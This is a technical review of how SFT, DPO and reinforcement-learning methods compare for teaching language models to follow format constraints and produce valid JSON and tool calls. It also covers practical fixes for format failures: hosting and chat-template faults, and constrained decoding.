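The evidence looks contradictory on whether a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning can skip the DPO stage. In Pyatkin and colleagues' matched runs, GRPO reached 85.8% on IFEval when it started from the SFT model and 89.7% when it started from the DPO model. The IFBench score was also 2 points higher with the DPO start, but that difference could easily be chance. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that doing both SFT and DPO first gives a better final result.

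Ettinger and colleagues found that skipping the DPO stage did not lower Olmo 3's IFEval score. The model scored 82.3% with DPO and 82.8% without it.

Both results make sense if the model carries over only what DPO taught it about constraints. Tülu 3's DPO stage raised IFEval by 8.3 points, and about 4 of those points remained after the reinforcement learning that followed. The DPO stage of Olmo 3 7B Think didn't raise IFEval, so there was no gain to carry over. A developer can test this in advance by comparing the model's format scores before and after DPO. If the score hasn't changed, DPO probably won't improve the final format score either, though the stage may still be worth keeping for reasoning or chat.

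Pyatkin and colleagues also tried skipping both SFT and DPO. They applied GRPO directly to three base models, using a template with instructions to reason before answering, and compared them with versions that had already been post-trained.

| Model family | IFEval, from base | IFEval, from post-trained | IFBench, from base | IFBench, from post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2 | 92.2 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
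| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8 | 89.1 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 46.6 | 44.6 |

(The post-trained Llama model is Tülu 3 8B after DPO.)

The shorter pipeline has the fewest stages of all the pipelines. It scores 1 to 4 points lower on IFEval and 2 to 10 points higher on IFBench, so it does not leave the model clearly worse at following constraints. However, the reasoning template may explain the IFBench gains, and the resulting models remain poor general assistants.

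### SFT against DPO

Two studies from 2025 compare DPO with plain supervised fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues used a version of IFEval that gives a model credit only if it passes all ten variants of a prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 312 steps on each of two datasets. The first was Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. To build the second, they wrote new variations on IFEval's prompts, sampled answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and kept the ones that passed the checks.

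Training on Alpaca lowered the score slightly, while training on the checked answers raised it steadily, to more than 45% after 200 steps. The algorithm was the same, so the difference came from the data. However, the checked dataset was very similar to the test, because its prompts were derived from the same 541 originals and the team removed only exact matches to test prompts.

Dong and colleagues also compared training techniques and found that DPO did worse than SFT. Wang and colleagues had found the reverse for LLaMA-3-8B, where one round of DPO did better than one round of fine-tuning on passing answers. The source of the training answers can explain the difference. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own passing answers, mostly to prompts it could already handle, so it had little to learn from SFT. In Dong and colleagues' later study, a much larger model wrote the answers,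 so there was more to learn from imitating them.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, tested what happens when the training data contain a misleading shortcut, as real preference data often do. If a stronger model wrote all the chosen answers and tends to open with a heading, for example, the policy may learn the heading along with the format. The team, from the data company Scale AI, planted such patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training examples and trained three Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used SFT, DPO and KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs.

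Three of their nine set-ups involved written constraints. In one, the correct training answers used a vocabulary of three words. The table gives average accuracy across the three models on a wider range of constraints.

| Share of misleading examples | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.5 | 40.1 | 38.4 |
| 90% | 32.9 | 37.1 | 39.9 |

With few misleading examples, the three methods were level. With many, SFT lost 5.6 points, DPO lost 3 and KTO didn't fall. This is mild evidence that methods that also train on wrong answers are less affected by misleading examples. In the other two set-ups, which required every sentence to end in a given word, SFT scored zero throughout and KTO scored under 1%. DPO averaged between 4% and 13%, but at the upper end most of that came from the 3B model, while the 70B model scored almost nothing.

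SFT also made three passes over the data, while the other two methods made one at a lower learning rate, so SFT had more opportunity to learn the shortcut. On this evidence, a developer would do better to clean the chosen answers than to assume that DPO won't pick up their quirks.

### The effect of fresh data

The comparisons of PPO or GRPO with DPO vary at least the algorithm and the training data, because in these comparisons PPO and GRPO train on fresh samples while DPO trains on a fixed dataset. Measuring how much of the difference comes from using fresh samples requires an experiment that keeps the algorithm and the reward the same.

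*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came close to doing that. In its system, one copy of the model generates the training answers and a second copy learns from them. Training is fully online if the first copy receives the second's latest weights after every update, and semi-online if it receives them less often. If it never receives them, all the answers come from the starting model, as in ordinary DPO on the model's own samples.

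Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A program checked final answers to mathematics problems against the known solutions, and a reward model scored replies to chat prompts. A GPT-4 model judged the two chat tests in this table, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
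| DPO, weights never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, refreshed every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

DPO gained about half as much as fully online training in mathematics and on AlpacaEval 2, and only a quarter as much on Arena-Hard, because its training answers were not refreshed and had gone out of date.

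In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. The developer still has to generate many answers, but can do so in large batches, without keeping the GPUs that generate answers in step with those that train the model. A pipeline much simpler than full reinforcement learning can therefore get most of the benefit of fresh data.

PPO also tolerates slightly stale answers. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* raised the number of prompts per batch from 64 to 512, so the policy had already changed several times before it was trained on the last answers in a batch. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average score fell only from 61.7 to 61.1.

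Besides freshness, Lanchantin and colleagues varied how they handled the reference model, keeping it fixed in some DPO runs and updating it along with the generating copy in others. Their mathematics and chat tasks also don't test format. A maths checker that looks for the right number will accept an answer even if a bullet point is missing.

### Answers from other models

Stale data and data from another model are separate problems, although people call both off-policy. Yan and colleagues tested the effect of data from another model by building four sets of DPO pairs for mathematics. The chosen answers came from either the policy or the dataset's solutions, and the rejected answers came from either the policy or Qwen1.5-7B, an older and weaker model. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two tests.

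| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | (before training) | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| From the policy | From the policy | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| From the dataset | From the policy | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| From the policy | From another model | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| From the dataset | From another model | 26.8 | 46.6 |

The smaller model improved substantially only when the policy wrote both answers in each pair, and rejected answers from another model made it worse. That fits the idea that a model learns most from its own mistakes. For the larger model, however, pairs in which neither answer came from the policy did nearly as well as the best set, so the benefit of using the policy's own answers is less reliable than it appears from the first column.

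The rejected answers seem to matter more than the chosen ones for the 13B model. Developers often take rejected answers from a weak model because they are cheap to generate and reliably bad. For format, the savings may not be worthwhile, because the weak model may make different errors from the model being trained.

The quality of the chosen answers can matter more than all of this. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training on a fixed set of answers from a much larger model beat online training on IFEval. Fresh data help only if the policy sometimes writes an answer worth imitating.

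### The effect of the reward source

Selecting among finished answers tests the reward model separately from the training algorithm, because the policy is not trained. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* sampled 16 answers per prompt from Tülu 2 13B and used each of four reward models to select the highest-scoring one. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 5% to between 19% and 22%, and the IFEval score rose from 43.4% to between 46.6% and 51.0%.

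Each reward model selected from the same set of answers. Reward models trained on preferences were thus very good at picking answers that another language model would rate highly, but only modestly good at picking ones that met the constraints. PPO with such a reward model can't be expected to do much better on format, however well it optimises.

Dong and colleagues used a program to do the same kind of selection. They let a model write several answers to each of the ten variants of a prompt, and gave credit if every variant had at least one passing answer. With three answers per variant, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the best open-weight model in the study, which had scored 71.0% with one answer per variant. More samples kept helping, up to about 12 per variant. The models and tests differ from those in the reward-model experiment, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable.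 But selection with a correct checker always finds a passing answer if the model has written one.

The same approach is useful without any training. A developer who can tolerate a few extra calls to the model can sample until the checker accepts an answer.

The reward can also change what a model learns when everything else stays nearly the same. In Pyatkin and colleagues' GRPO runs, adding a preference reward to the checker lowered the IFEval score by about 6 points, which is more than most of the differences between algorithms in the 2024 comparisons.

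### What is left for the algorithm

DPO and reinforcement learning differ little in performance when they use the same reward and equally fresh responses. In Lanchantin and colleagues' fully online runs, DPO and GRPO scored within a point of each other on both mathematics tests in the table. On chat, DPO scored 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, DPO led by 4 points with one GPT-4 model as judge, and GRPO led by 4 with another. This study is also the closest thing to an up-to-date comparison of RLHF with DPO, since both algorithms used the same reward model on the chat prompts.

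Rejection sampling, by contrast, stayed well behind GRPO in Chaudhry's experiment, even with new samples between rounds. Algorithms that use wrong answers seem to do better than those that discard them. It may not matter much whether they use them through the DPO loss or through GRPO's advantages.

If constraints behaved like mathematics, stale data would account for roughly a third to three fifths of the 9-point IFEval gap between GRPO and DPO on Tülu 3 8B. DPO gained 4.1 points over the SFT model, and GRPO gained 13.0. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, DPO without refreshed data achieved between 44% and 56% of the online gain. At that ratio, online DPO would have gained 7 to 9 points on IFEval. The rest of the gap could come from using other models' answers, the smaller number of answers per prompt, the setting of β or the loss itself.

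That estimate applies a percentage from one task to another, so it may be badly off. A direct test would use the same SFT model, prompts and checkers in four runs: DPO on other models' answers, DPO on the model's own answers sampled once, DPO with new answers every 100 updates, and GRPO. A GRPO run of the kind Pyatkin and colleagues describe costs about $400, and each of the others would cost no more than that, so the whole experiment would cost less than $2,000. The IFEval score alone would be enough to distinguish the main explanations, but IFBench's 300 prompts would again be too few to detect a difference of 3 points.

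## Comparisons on JSON and other structured output

Keeping to a word limit and filling in a schema may be quite separate skills. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models turn images into JSON and whether other benchmarks predicted the results. Across a small group of models, the share of outputs that fit the schema had a correlation of −0.26 with IFEval scores, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.60 with scores on a tool-calling benchmark. GRPO's 9-point lead over DPO on IFEval therefore may not carry over to JSON.

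Most of the direct evidence on JSON compares reinforcement learning only with SFT. *SO-Bench* does this, as does the largest schema study, *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Liquid AI trained a model for IFStruct but reported no comparison with any other method. Only Hu and Wu also tested DPO, and none of the four studies tested rejection sampling.

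### DPO and GRPO on a recipe schema

The task in Hu and Wu's *RL-Struct*, writing a recipe as a JSON object with ingredients, steps and nutritional information, is close to the chickpea request. Hu and Wu trained Qwen3-4B on recipes from Food.com with four methods. For DPO, they sampled several outputs per prompt from the SFT model and paired a valid one with one that had a syntax error or a missing field. For GRPO, they gave the largest rewards for output that parses and contains every required field, and smaller ones for a code fence, overlap with the reference recipe and a reasonable length.

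The scores are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Output parses as JSON | Structural accuracy | Invented fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.1 | 65.4 | 14.1 |
| DPO | 88.4 | 82.5 | 6.5 |
| PPO | 91.5 | 89.1 | 1.8 |
| GRPO | 92.1 | 89.7 | 1.5 |

DPO achieved about 80% of GRPO's gain over SFT in parsing, and 70% of its gain in structural accuracy. The remaining difference matters in a chain of calls because, if failures are independent, the chance that twenty replies in a row all parse is 19% with GRPO, 8% with DPO and 0.1% with SFT. GRPO took about 18% longer to train than DPO, so the extra time looks worthwhile on this task.

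Hu and Wu suggest that DPO is worse than GRPO at exploring the space of valid outputs. But as with written constraints, their experiment compares two complete procedures, and two other differences could also explain the result. GRPO drew new samples throughout training, while the DPO pairs came from the SFT model. GRPO's reward also measured overlap with the reference recipe, whereas the DPO pairs only separated valid output from invalid.

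Structural accuracy is also a loose standard. When Hu and Wu removed the reward for parsing, 85.2% of outputs still counted as structurally accurate but only 68.3% parsed, so at least one in six met that standard without parsing. The structure reward checks only that the required field names appear, so it would accept `"minutes": "10"`. The reward for a code fence would teach the model to violate the chickpea request, which asks for one JSON object and nothing else. Anyone who reuses this training setup should replace both rewards with a checker for their own schema.

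On school mathematics problems answered in JSON, GRPO reached 85.4% structural accuracy and SFT 58.2%. On tool calls, GRPO scored 91.2% and SFT 70.1%. Hu and Wu report no DPO scores for these two tasks. They present the results as evidence that the model can follow unseen schemas, but they also say in their limitations section that the training is specific to a schema and that an entirely new one may require retraining.

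The exact figures may be unreliable. The paper gives the untrained model's structural accuracy on the mathematics task as 15.2% in its table and 25.5% in its text. The untrained model's "zero-shot" scores on recipes are identical to those listed elsewhere for GPT-3.5, a different model. The ranking of the four methods is plausible, but it comes from one model and one schema.

### When valid examples are scarce

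Lu and colleagues used far more schemas, collecting about 40,000 from GitHub and a public schema library. They trained on 36,960 and kept 3,746 for a test called SchemaBench. The schemas average about 36,000 characters and 17 levels of nesting, so they are much harder than a list of two recipes.

SchemaBench has three tasks:

- **Complex schemas.** The model writes any JSON object that fits the schema.
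- **Custom formats.** Some fields carry extra rules in plain language, such as a strong password or a Linux file path.
- **Escaping.** The model copies a string full of backslashes and quotation marks into a field without breaking the JSON.

For reinforcement learning, Lu and colleagues added a validator's score to that of a learned reward model. The validator's score is the share of the output's tokens that are correct, and output that doesn't parse can still get some credit. The team used PPO's clipped update, but compared each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt, much as GRPO does.

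| Model and training | Complex | Custom | Escaping | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 64.3 | 33.1 | 12.0 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 74.6 | 46.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL | 90.5 | 78.7 | 69.9 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 49.8 | 27.3 | 8.4 | 28.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SFT | 71.7 | 45.5 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RL | 82.3 | 66.1 | 69.1 | 72.5 |

Reinforcement learning beat SFT by 19 points on the larger model and 16 on the smaller one, with a standard error of about 1 point for each difference. GPT-4o, a leading model when the study began, scored 61.1% overall, about the same as the 8B model after SFT.

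SFT was at a serious disadvantage, however, because the team could not produce enough valid JSON for the model to imitate. The team tried automatic generators and prompting other models, but neither worked at scale for complex schemas. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the policy generates its own outputs and the validator scores them.

Rejection sampling also avoids the need for existing examples, because a validator can pick out correct outputs from the model's own samples. Llama 3.1 8B passed 64% of the complex-schema prompts before any training, so a few samples per prompt would probably have supplied correct examples for most of them. Rejection sampling might have struggled more with escaping, where the model passed 12% before training. The study didn't test rejection sampling, so it is good evidence that a validator can replace missing examples, but weak evidence that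 a developer needs reinforcement learning to use one.

Part of the lead may also come from reasoning. Lu and colleagues trained the policy to write comments inside the JSON, explaining each field as it went. They tested this and the partial-credit validator separately on the 3B model, in short runs of 10,000 samples:

| Reinforcement learning with | SchemaBench, overall |
|---|---|
| (before training) | 28.5 |
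| A pass-or-fail reward | 31.2 |
| Partial credit as well | 35.6 |
| Comments in the JSON as well, without partial credit | 44.9 |

The comments helped much more than the finer reward. If the SFT model wrote no comments, some of the gap in the main results comes from the reasoning written before each field rather than from the training algorithm. SchemaBench ignores comments, but standard JSON doesn't allow them, so a developer has to strip them out or use a more permissive parser.

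The paper's conclusion that reinforcement learning preserves general ability better than SFT holds for the 8B model but not for the 3B model. The 8B model's score on MATH-500 problems answered in JSON fell from 85.6% to 63.8% after SFT but rose to 88.0% after reinforcement learning. The 3B model scored slightly lower after reinforcement learning than after SFT on MATH-500 (43.2% against 44.4%), and 3.5 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (58.0% against 61.5%).

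### Tool calls

A tool call is a structured output that names a function and fills in its arguments. Lu and colleagues tested their models on the live part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, with a JSON schema describing the required call, and got opposite results for the two model sizes.

| Test category | 8B, SFT | 8B, RL | 3B, SFT | 3B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool available | 72.1 | 72.1 | 74.0 | 65.5 |
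| Several tools to choose from | 68.8 | 73.1 | 74.6 | 64.2 |
| No suitable tool, so no call | 25.5 | 65.7 | 47.2 | 45.0 |
| Overall, including smaller categories | 52.7 | 70.1 | 64.1 | 57.0 |

The 17-point lead of reinforcement learning on the 8B model has little to do with format, since about 90% of it comes from requests where no tool fits and the model should not call one. When one tool was available, the two methods tied. On the 3B model, SFT was 7 points ahead overall, and 8 to 10 points ahead in the two categories that most directly test writing a correct call. The paper nonetheless presents the 57.0% as a sign that reinforcement learning is superior.

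The training data probably explain this result. The SFT data included 50,000 tool-calling examples from three public datasets, while reinforcement learning used SchemaBench's training schemas. Only SFT therefore trained the model directly on the tested task; reinforcement learning relied on transfer from other schemas. Training on so many tool calls may also have taught the 8B SFT model to call a tool even when none was needed. Developers training a model to call tools should include requests that need no call, whichever method they use.

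### When a stronger model writes the examples

In *SO-Bench*, SFT clearly outperformed reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues at Apple trained an internal 3B model on examples that frontier models had written and refined. The model received an image, a JSON schema and a request, such as saving the items on a photographed menu. The reinforcement-learning run used 14,000 of these examples and scored the model's outputs against the reference answers. One SFT run trained the model to imitate the reference answers in the same 14,000 examples.

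| Training | Output fits the schema | Fields matched | All fields matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 58.7 | 45.6 | 4.4 |
| RL, 14,000 examples | 72.0 | 47.1 | 4.9 |
| SFT, the same 14,000 | 81.3 | 54.9 | 6.5 |
| SFT, 50,000 other examples | 85.8 | 56.5 | 7.1 |
| SFT on 50,000, then RL on 14,000 | 86.6 | 56.9 | 6.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised schema validity by 13 points but the share of matching fields by only 1.5 points. SFT did better on both measures. Adding reinforcement learning after the larger SFT run raised validity by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance on a test of about 1,800 items.

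Feng and colleagues suspect that their 3B model is too limited to learn much from its own outputs and gains more from imitating frontier models. Other results fit this explanation. Reinforcement learning worked better for Lu and colleagues, who had few valid examples to imitate, while SFT worked better for Apple, which had thousands of good ones. On written constraints, training a small model on a fixed set of answers from the much larger DeepSeek v3.1 also worked better than training it online on its own answers.

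The reward design may also have limited the gains from reinforcement learning. Invalid JSON scored −0.1. Valid JSON scored the square of its share of matching fields, multiplied by 0.8 if it broke the schema. At the starting average of 45.6% matching fields, following the schema raises the reward from 0.166 to 0.208, as does matching 51% of fields while still breaking the schema. Prioritizing the schema therefore brought little extra reward. A pass-or-fail reward for schema validity might have narrowed the gap in that column, though it would not have helped the model read values from the image.

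One weakness of imitation is that the model learns the structures it sees. Feng and colleagues trained one model on about 18,000 examples, all from screenshots of user interfaces, whose schemas were slightly shallower than average. On other images, the model often extracted some of the right information but put it into a shallow or flat object instead of the nested one the schema required. A model trained only on synthetic schemas did much worse on real schemas than models whose training included real ones. A developer who generates examples with a stronger model should use schemas at least as deep as those in the application.

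### Syntax and content

*Dissecting Post-Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares SFT with reinforcement learning for converting PDFs to Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, tables and other layout. SFT made a negligible difference, especially on complex tables and formulas, while reinforcement learning improved results substantially.

The study's explanation is that SFT mainly teaches the predictable parts of the output. In a table, the marks that separate cells follow a fixed pattern, which the model learns well by imitation. The cell contents are much harder to predict, and SFT is less effective at teaching them. The reward measures the accuracy of the finished document, so it also trains the model to get the contents right.

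*SO-Bench* found nearly the reverse: reinforcement learning improved the form of the output much more than its content. The two results are compatible if reinforcement learning improves whatever the reward measures and the model can already sometimes do. Apple's model broke the schema in 41% of its outputs at the start, so it had many easy formatting errors to correct. A document parser that already writes well-formed Markdown has more room to improve its content.

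On the study's account, SFT, the lighter method, suits strict format adherence because brackets, commas and field names are the predictable part of a JSON object. If a model's failures are mostly of this kind and the developer has good examples, it is sensible to try SFT before paying for reinforcement learning. SFT may not be enough, though. In Hu and Wu's results, 28% of outputs still didn't parse after SFT on a single recipe schema.

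### Training a very small model on IFStruct

Liquid AI used GRPO to train LFM2.5-350M on prompts made the same way as IFStruct's test prompts but kept separate from them. The pass rate rose from 21.1% to 44.9%, a gain of more than 15 standard errors.

The company built the test, the training data and the model, so the model's scores on other organisations' tests are a useful check. Its score rose only from 43.8% to 46.0% on the text formats in StructEval, but from 56.1% to 68.0% on the text part of Interfaze's Structured Output Benchmark. Some of what the model learned carries over to other tests, but the amount varies a lot.

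Liquid AI also points out that the trained model beats Qwen3.5-4B, which is more than ten times larger and scored 36.3%. That comparison means little, because Qwen3.5-4B's score seems to depend heavily on its settings. Since Liquid AI reports no SFT or DPO run on the same prompts, the result shows that a model this small can learn the task with GRPO, but not that GRPO was necessary.

A post on Hugging Face's blog by Leonie Monigatti, Ben Burtenshaw and Sergio Paniego describes a much cheaper replication of Liquid AI's experiment. According to Plushcap's *Content Deep Dive*, they ran 100 GRPO steps on about 500 examples, using a free GPU and a LoRA adapter with about 6 million trainable parameters. The IFStruct score rose to 29.7%, from 22.6% in their own test of the starting model. This gain is about 30% of Liquid AI's. Monigatti also contributed to Liquid AI's original post, so the replication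 is not fully independent.

Nearly all the improvement was in JSON, where the pass rate rose from 18.0% to 31.9%, while the pass rate for YAML changed little. The model seems to have learned habits specific to JSON rather than how to follow a schema in general, so a developer who needs both formats should train and test on both.

### Formats the model rarely gets right

Reinforcement learning can't reward a format that the policy never produces. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent that had to call tools in a format it had not seen. The agent needed an SFT stage before reinforcement learning because its outputs weren't well formed enough to grade.

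*Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same difficulty with a model that had to build a small database and look up facts in it. The team applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with a dedicated prompt and rewards for correct format. The model still struggled to write valid structured output and answered from memory instead of using the database.

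A short SFT stage was enough to fix this. The team started reinforcement learning from checkpoints saved at different points in SFT. The early checkpoints scored lower at first but improved quickly, and eventually performed about as well as the later ones. For an unfamiliar format, SFT may only need to continue until the model produces some correct outputs.

This is consistent with the runs in which Pyatkin and colleagues applied GRPO to base models and got good IFEval scores. A base model will sometimes write fewer than 100 words or avoid commas by accident, but it is very unlikely to produce the exact syntax of a tool it has never seen.

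*When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?*, a controlled comparison on structured generation published by Microsoft in August 2026, found that room for improvement after SFT is not enough by itself for GRPO to help. One likely reason is that GRPO learns only from prompts whose sampled outputs include both passes and failures. A model that always passes half its prompts and always fails the other half has 50 points left to gain but learns nothing, while a model that passes each prompt half the time has the same average score and learns from almost every prompt.

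A developer can tell these cases apart before paying for a training run by sampling eight answers per prompt from the SFT model, running the checker on them, and counting the prompts that produce both passes and failures. If few do, and most of the others produce only failures, more examples from a stronger model are likely to help more than reinforcement learning. The same samples can be used for a round of rejection sampling or to build DPO pairs, so trying these lighter methods on the schema first costs little extra.

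## Choosing a pipeline and repairing format failures

Some format failures in open-weight models come from the software that runs the model, and constrained decoding can prevent many others. Developers should try to fix these first, and train the model only for the failures that remain.

### Sorting the failures

The first step is to read a few hundred of the outputs the checker rejected and sort them by cause. If a cause accounts for 20% of a sample of 300 failures, the margin of error on that share is about 4.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to decide what to repair first.

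| Cause | Typical sign | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template or host | The model continues the user's text, or the same weights do better elsewhere | Compare with a reference host |
| Truncation | The output stops partway and the host reports a length limit | Raise the limit or shorten the reasoning |
| Extra prose | A correct object follows "Sure!" | Constrained decoding |
| Syntax | A comma too many, an unescaped quotation mark | Constrained decoding |
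| Schema | An invented field, `"10"` instead of `10` | Constrained decoding |
| Wrong values | The output fits the schema but a value is wrong, or breaks a rule the schema can't express | A clearer prompt, then training |

A template fault can cause any of the other failures, so it makes sense to make repairs in order from the top of the table and repeat the test after each one.

### The same weights on different hosts

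Many developers rent an open-weight model from a company that runs it for them. In November 2025 Moonshot AI compared hosts of Kimi K2, a predecessor of Kimi K3. The test program, described in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, sends each host the same 4,000 requests and checks whether the tool calls that come back fit their schemas. These are some of the results for the version called K2 0905:

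| Host | Tool calls | Calls that fit the schema | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.5% |
| vLLM (open-source software) | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.0% |
| SGLang (open-source software) | 1,269 | 928 | 73.1% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0% |

The 28-point spread is about three times GRPO's lead over DPO on IFEval, and it arose without any retraining. A provider that does well with one model may not do well with the next. DeepInfra scored 100% with K2 0905 but 86.9% with K2 Thinking.

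Moonshot sells access to its own API, so it has a commercial interest in these comparisons. Its official API scores 100% with constrained decoding, which keeps the model to the tools in the request. A host at 72% may be running the weights correctly but without constrained decoding. Moonshot advises hosts to add it, saying that a model has no built-in way to enforce a schema.

Other differences between hosts are plain faults. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an early attempt to run K2 0905 on vLLM, which produced only 218 valid tool calls where the official API produced 1,286. The engineer found three causes:

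- **A missing marker.** The chat template, which turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, should end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. vLLM dropped the setting that adds it, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text.
- **A mangled empty message.** vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt.
- **A strict parser.** The model sometimes labelled a call `search:2` instead of `functions.search:2`. The parser then crashed and discarded the whole call, even if its arguments were correct.

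Repairing the template raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that weren't included in the current request.

The share of calls that fit the schema fell during these repairs, from 88% (218 of 248) to 76% (1,007 of 1,325), because the broken set-up had made so few calls. A developer who watched only that share would have concluded that the repairs made things worse. It is safer to measure correct replies as a share of all requests that needed one.

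The engineer found the missing marker by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished text to a lower-level interface that applies no template, which eliminated most of the failures. This test can be repeated in an afternoon, and comparing the token IDs that reach the model each way confirms whether the prompts differ.

Sampling settings are another common cause. Moonshot AI reports in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that wrong settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users had seen, and its API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that hosts of the same model also differ in how much text they accept and how they report errors. A host with a short limit can cut off a long schema or answer, and if it reports errors badly, the developer may not be told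 about the cut.

### Blocking invalid tokens

Once the host works properly, the next thing to try is constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the required format. Suppose the model has written `"minutes": ` and assigns 60% probability to digits that could start a permitted number, 30% to a quotation mark and 10% to other tokens. The decoder sets the last two probabilities to zero and divides the rest by 0.6, so a digit that had a 24% chance now has 40%. It repeats this at every token.

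This guarantees that a finished output fits the schema, if the software supports every rule in the schema. The object can still be truncated. The guarantee covers all four of the original chickpea failures: the extra prose, the stray comma, the invented field and the number in quotation marks.

Constrained decoding can't make the model choose the right value. Liquid AI notes that the model's probabilities still have to reflect what the user asked for, and the decoder looks only one token ahead. For example, say a model is generating a recipe for a chickpea stew that takes 90 minutes, but the schema only allows times from 5 to 60 minutes. If the tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, the decoder permits the 9, because 9 is a valid time, then blocks the 0, because 90 is not. The recipe then fits the schema but gives the cooking time as 9 minutes.

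Without the block, the checker would have rejected `90` and the program could have asked again. Constrained decoding can therefore hide a failure that would otherwise be caught. The same thing happens in data extraction when the schema requires a number that the document doesn't contain, because the model has to make one up. The schema should therefore allow an empty value wherever the answer may be missing.

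### Do format restrictions harm reasoning?

Some researchers object, more seriously, that a model reasons worse when it has to answer in a strict format. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that JSON mode could hinder reasoning but improved accuracy on classification tasks. Looser restrictions generally did less harm. dottxt, which makes constrained-decoding software, replied that the comparison between restricted and free answers was unfair.

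The dispute mixes up two possible causes of lost accuracy, the instruction to use a format and the blocking of tokens. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated them in *The Format Tax*. They gave six open-weight models problems in mathematics, science and logic, with thinking turned off, and asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The instruction alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and blocking tokens lowered it by another 1.6 points. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss from either cause, 36 had a significant loss from the instruction alone.

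JSON, the format that matters most here, had a larger effect than the averages on the competition mathematics problems, where the six models lost an average of 6.6 points when asked for it and 11.0 when the decoder also enforced it. Enforcing an unfamiliar format can also reduce accuracy severely. GPT-5.4 nano, a closed model, lost 59 points in mathematics under enforced XML, often writing a placeholder instead of the answer, but lost only 3 when merely asked for XML.

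Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, defend the method with a proof and with tests on eleven open models. Let Zₜ be the share of probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at step *t* of the correct answer. Then:

> probability with blocking = probability without blocking / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Blocking invalid tokens never makes the correct answer less likely, because the decoder divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, which is at most 1. If the model would write the correct object half the time and the decoder removes 20% of the probability at only one token, the chance of a correct object rises to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%.

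The proof assumes that the correct answer fits the schema and that the reasoning before it is already fixed. Nguyen and colleagues agree that accuracy could rise or fall if the decoder also restricts the reasoning. Their experiments fit this. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names, Qwen3.5-9B scored 77.0% when it had to reason inside a JSON field. When it reasoned freely and a second model put the answer into JSON, the score was 89.6% without blocking and 91.6% with it. Some of the gain from blocking came from limiting the decoder to answers of exactly four letters. Qwen3-8B, however, did better when it reasoned inside the JSON.

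The two teams also scored answers differently, which explains much of their disagreement. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning, so they gave credit for correct answers in broken JSON. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if a program couldn't extract it, which gave blocking an advantage. Their scoring is more useful to a developer whose program has to read the output.

The studies agree on a practical remedy, which is to let the model reason first and restrict only the final answer. When Lee and colleagues had the models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in 2. Turning on thinking helped in 43 but hurt in 11. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) avoids most of that increase by applying the restriction partway through a single answer,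 once the model has finished reasoning. All the outputs were valid, and each used 5 to 20 extra tokens.

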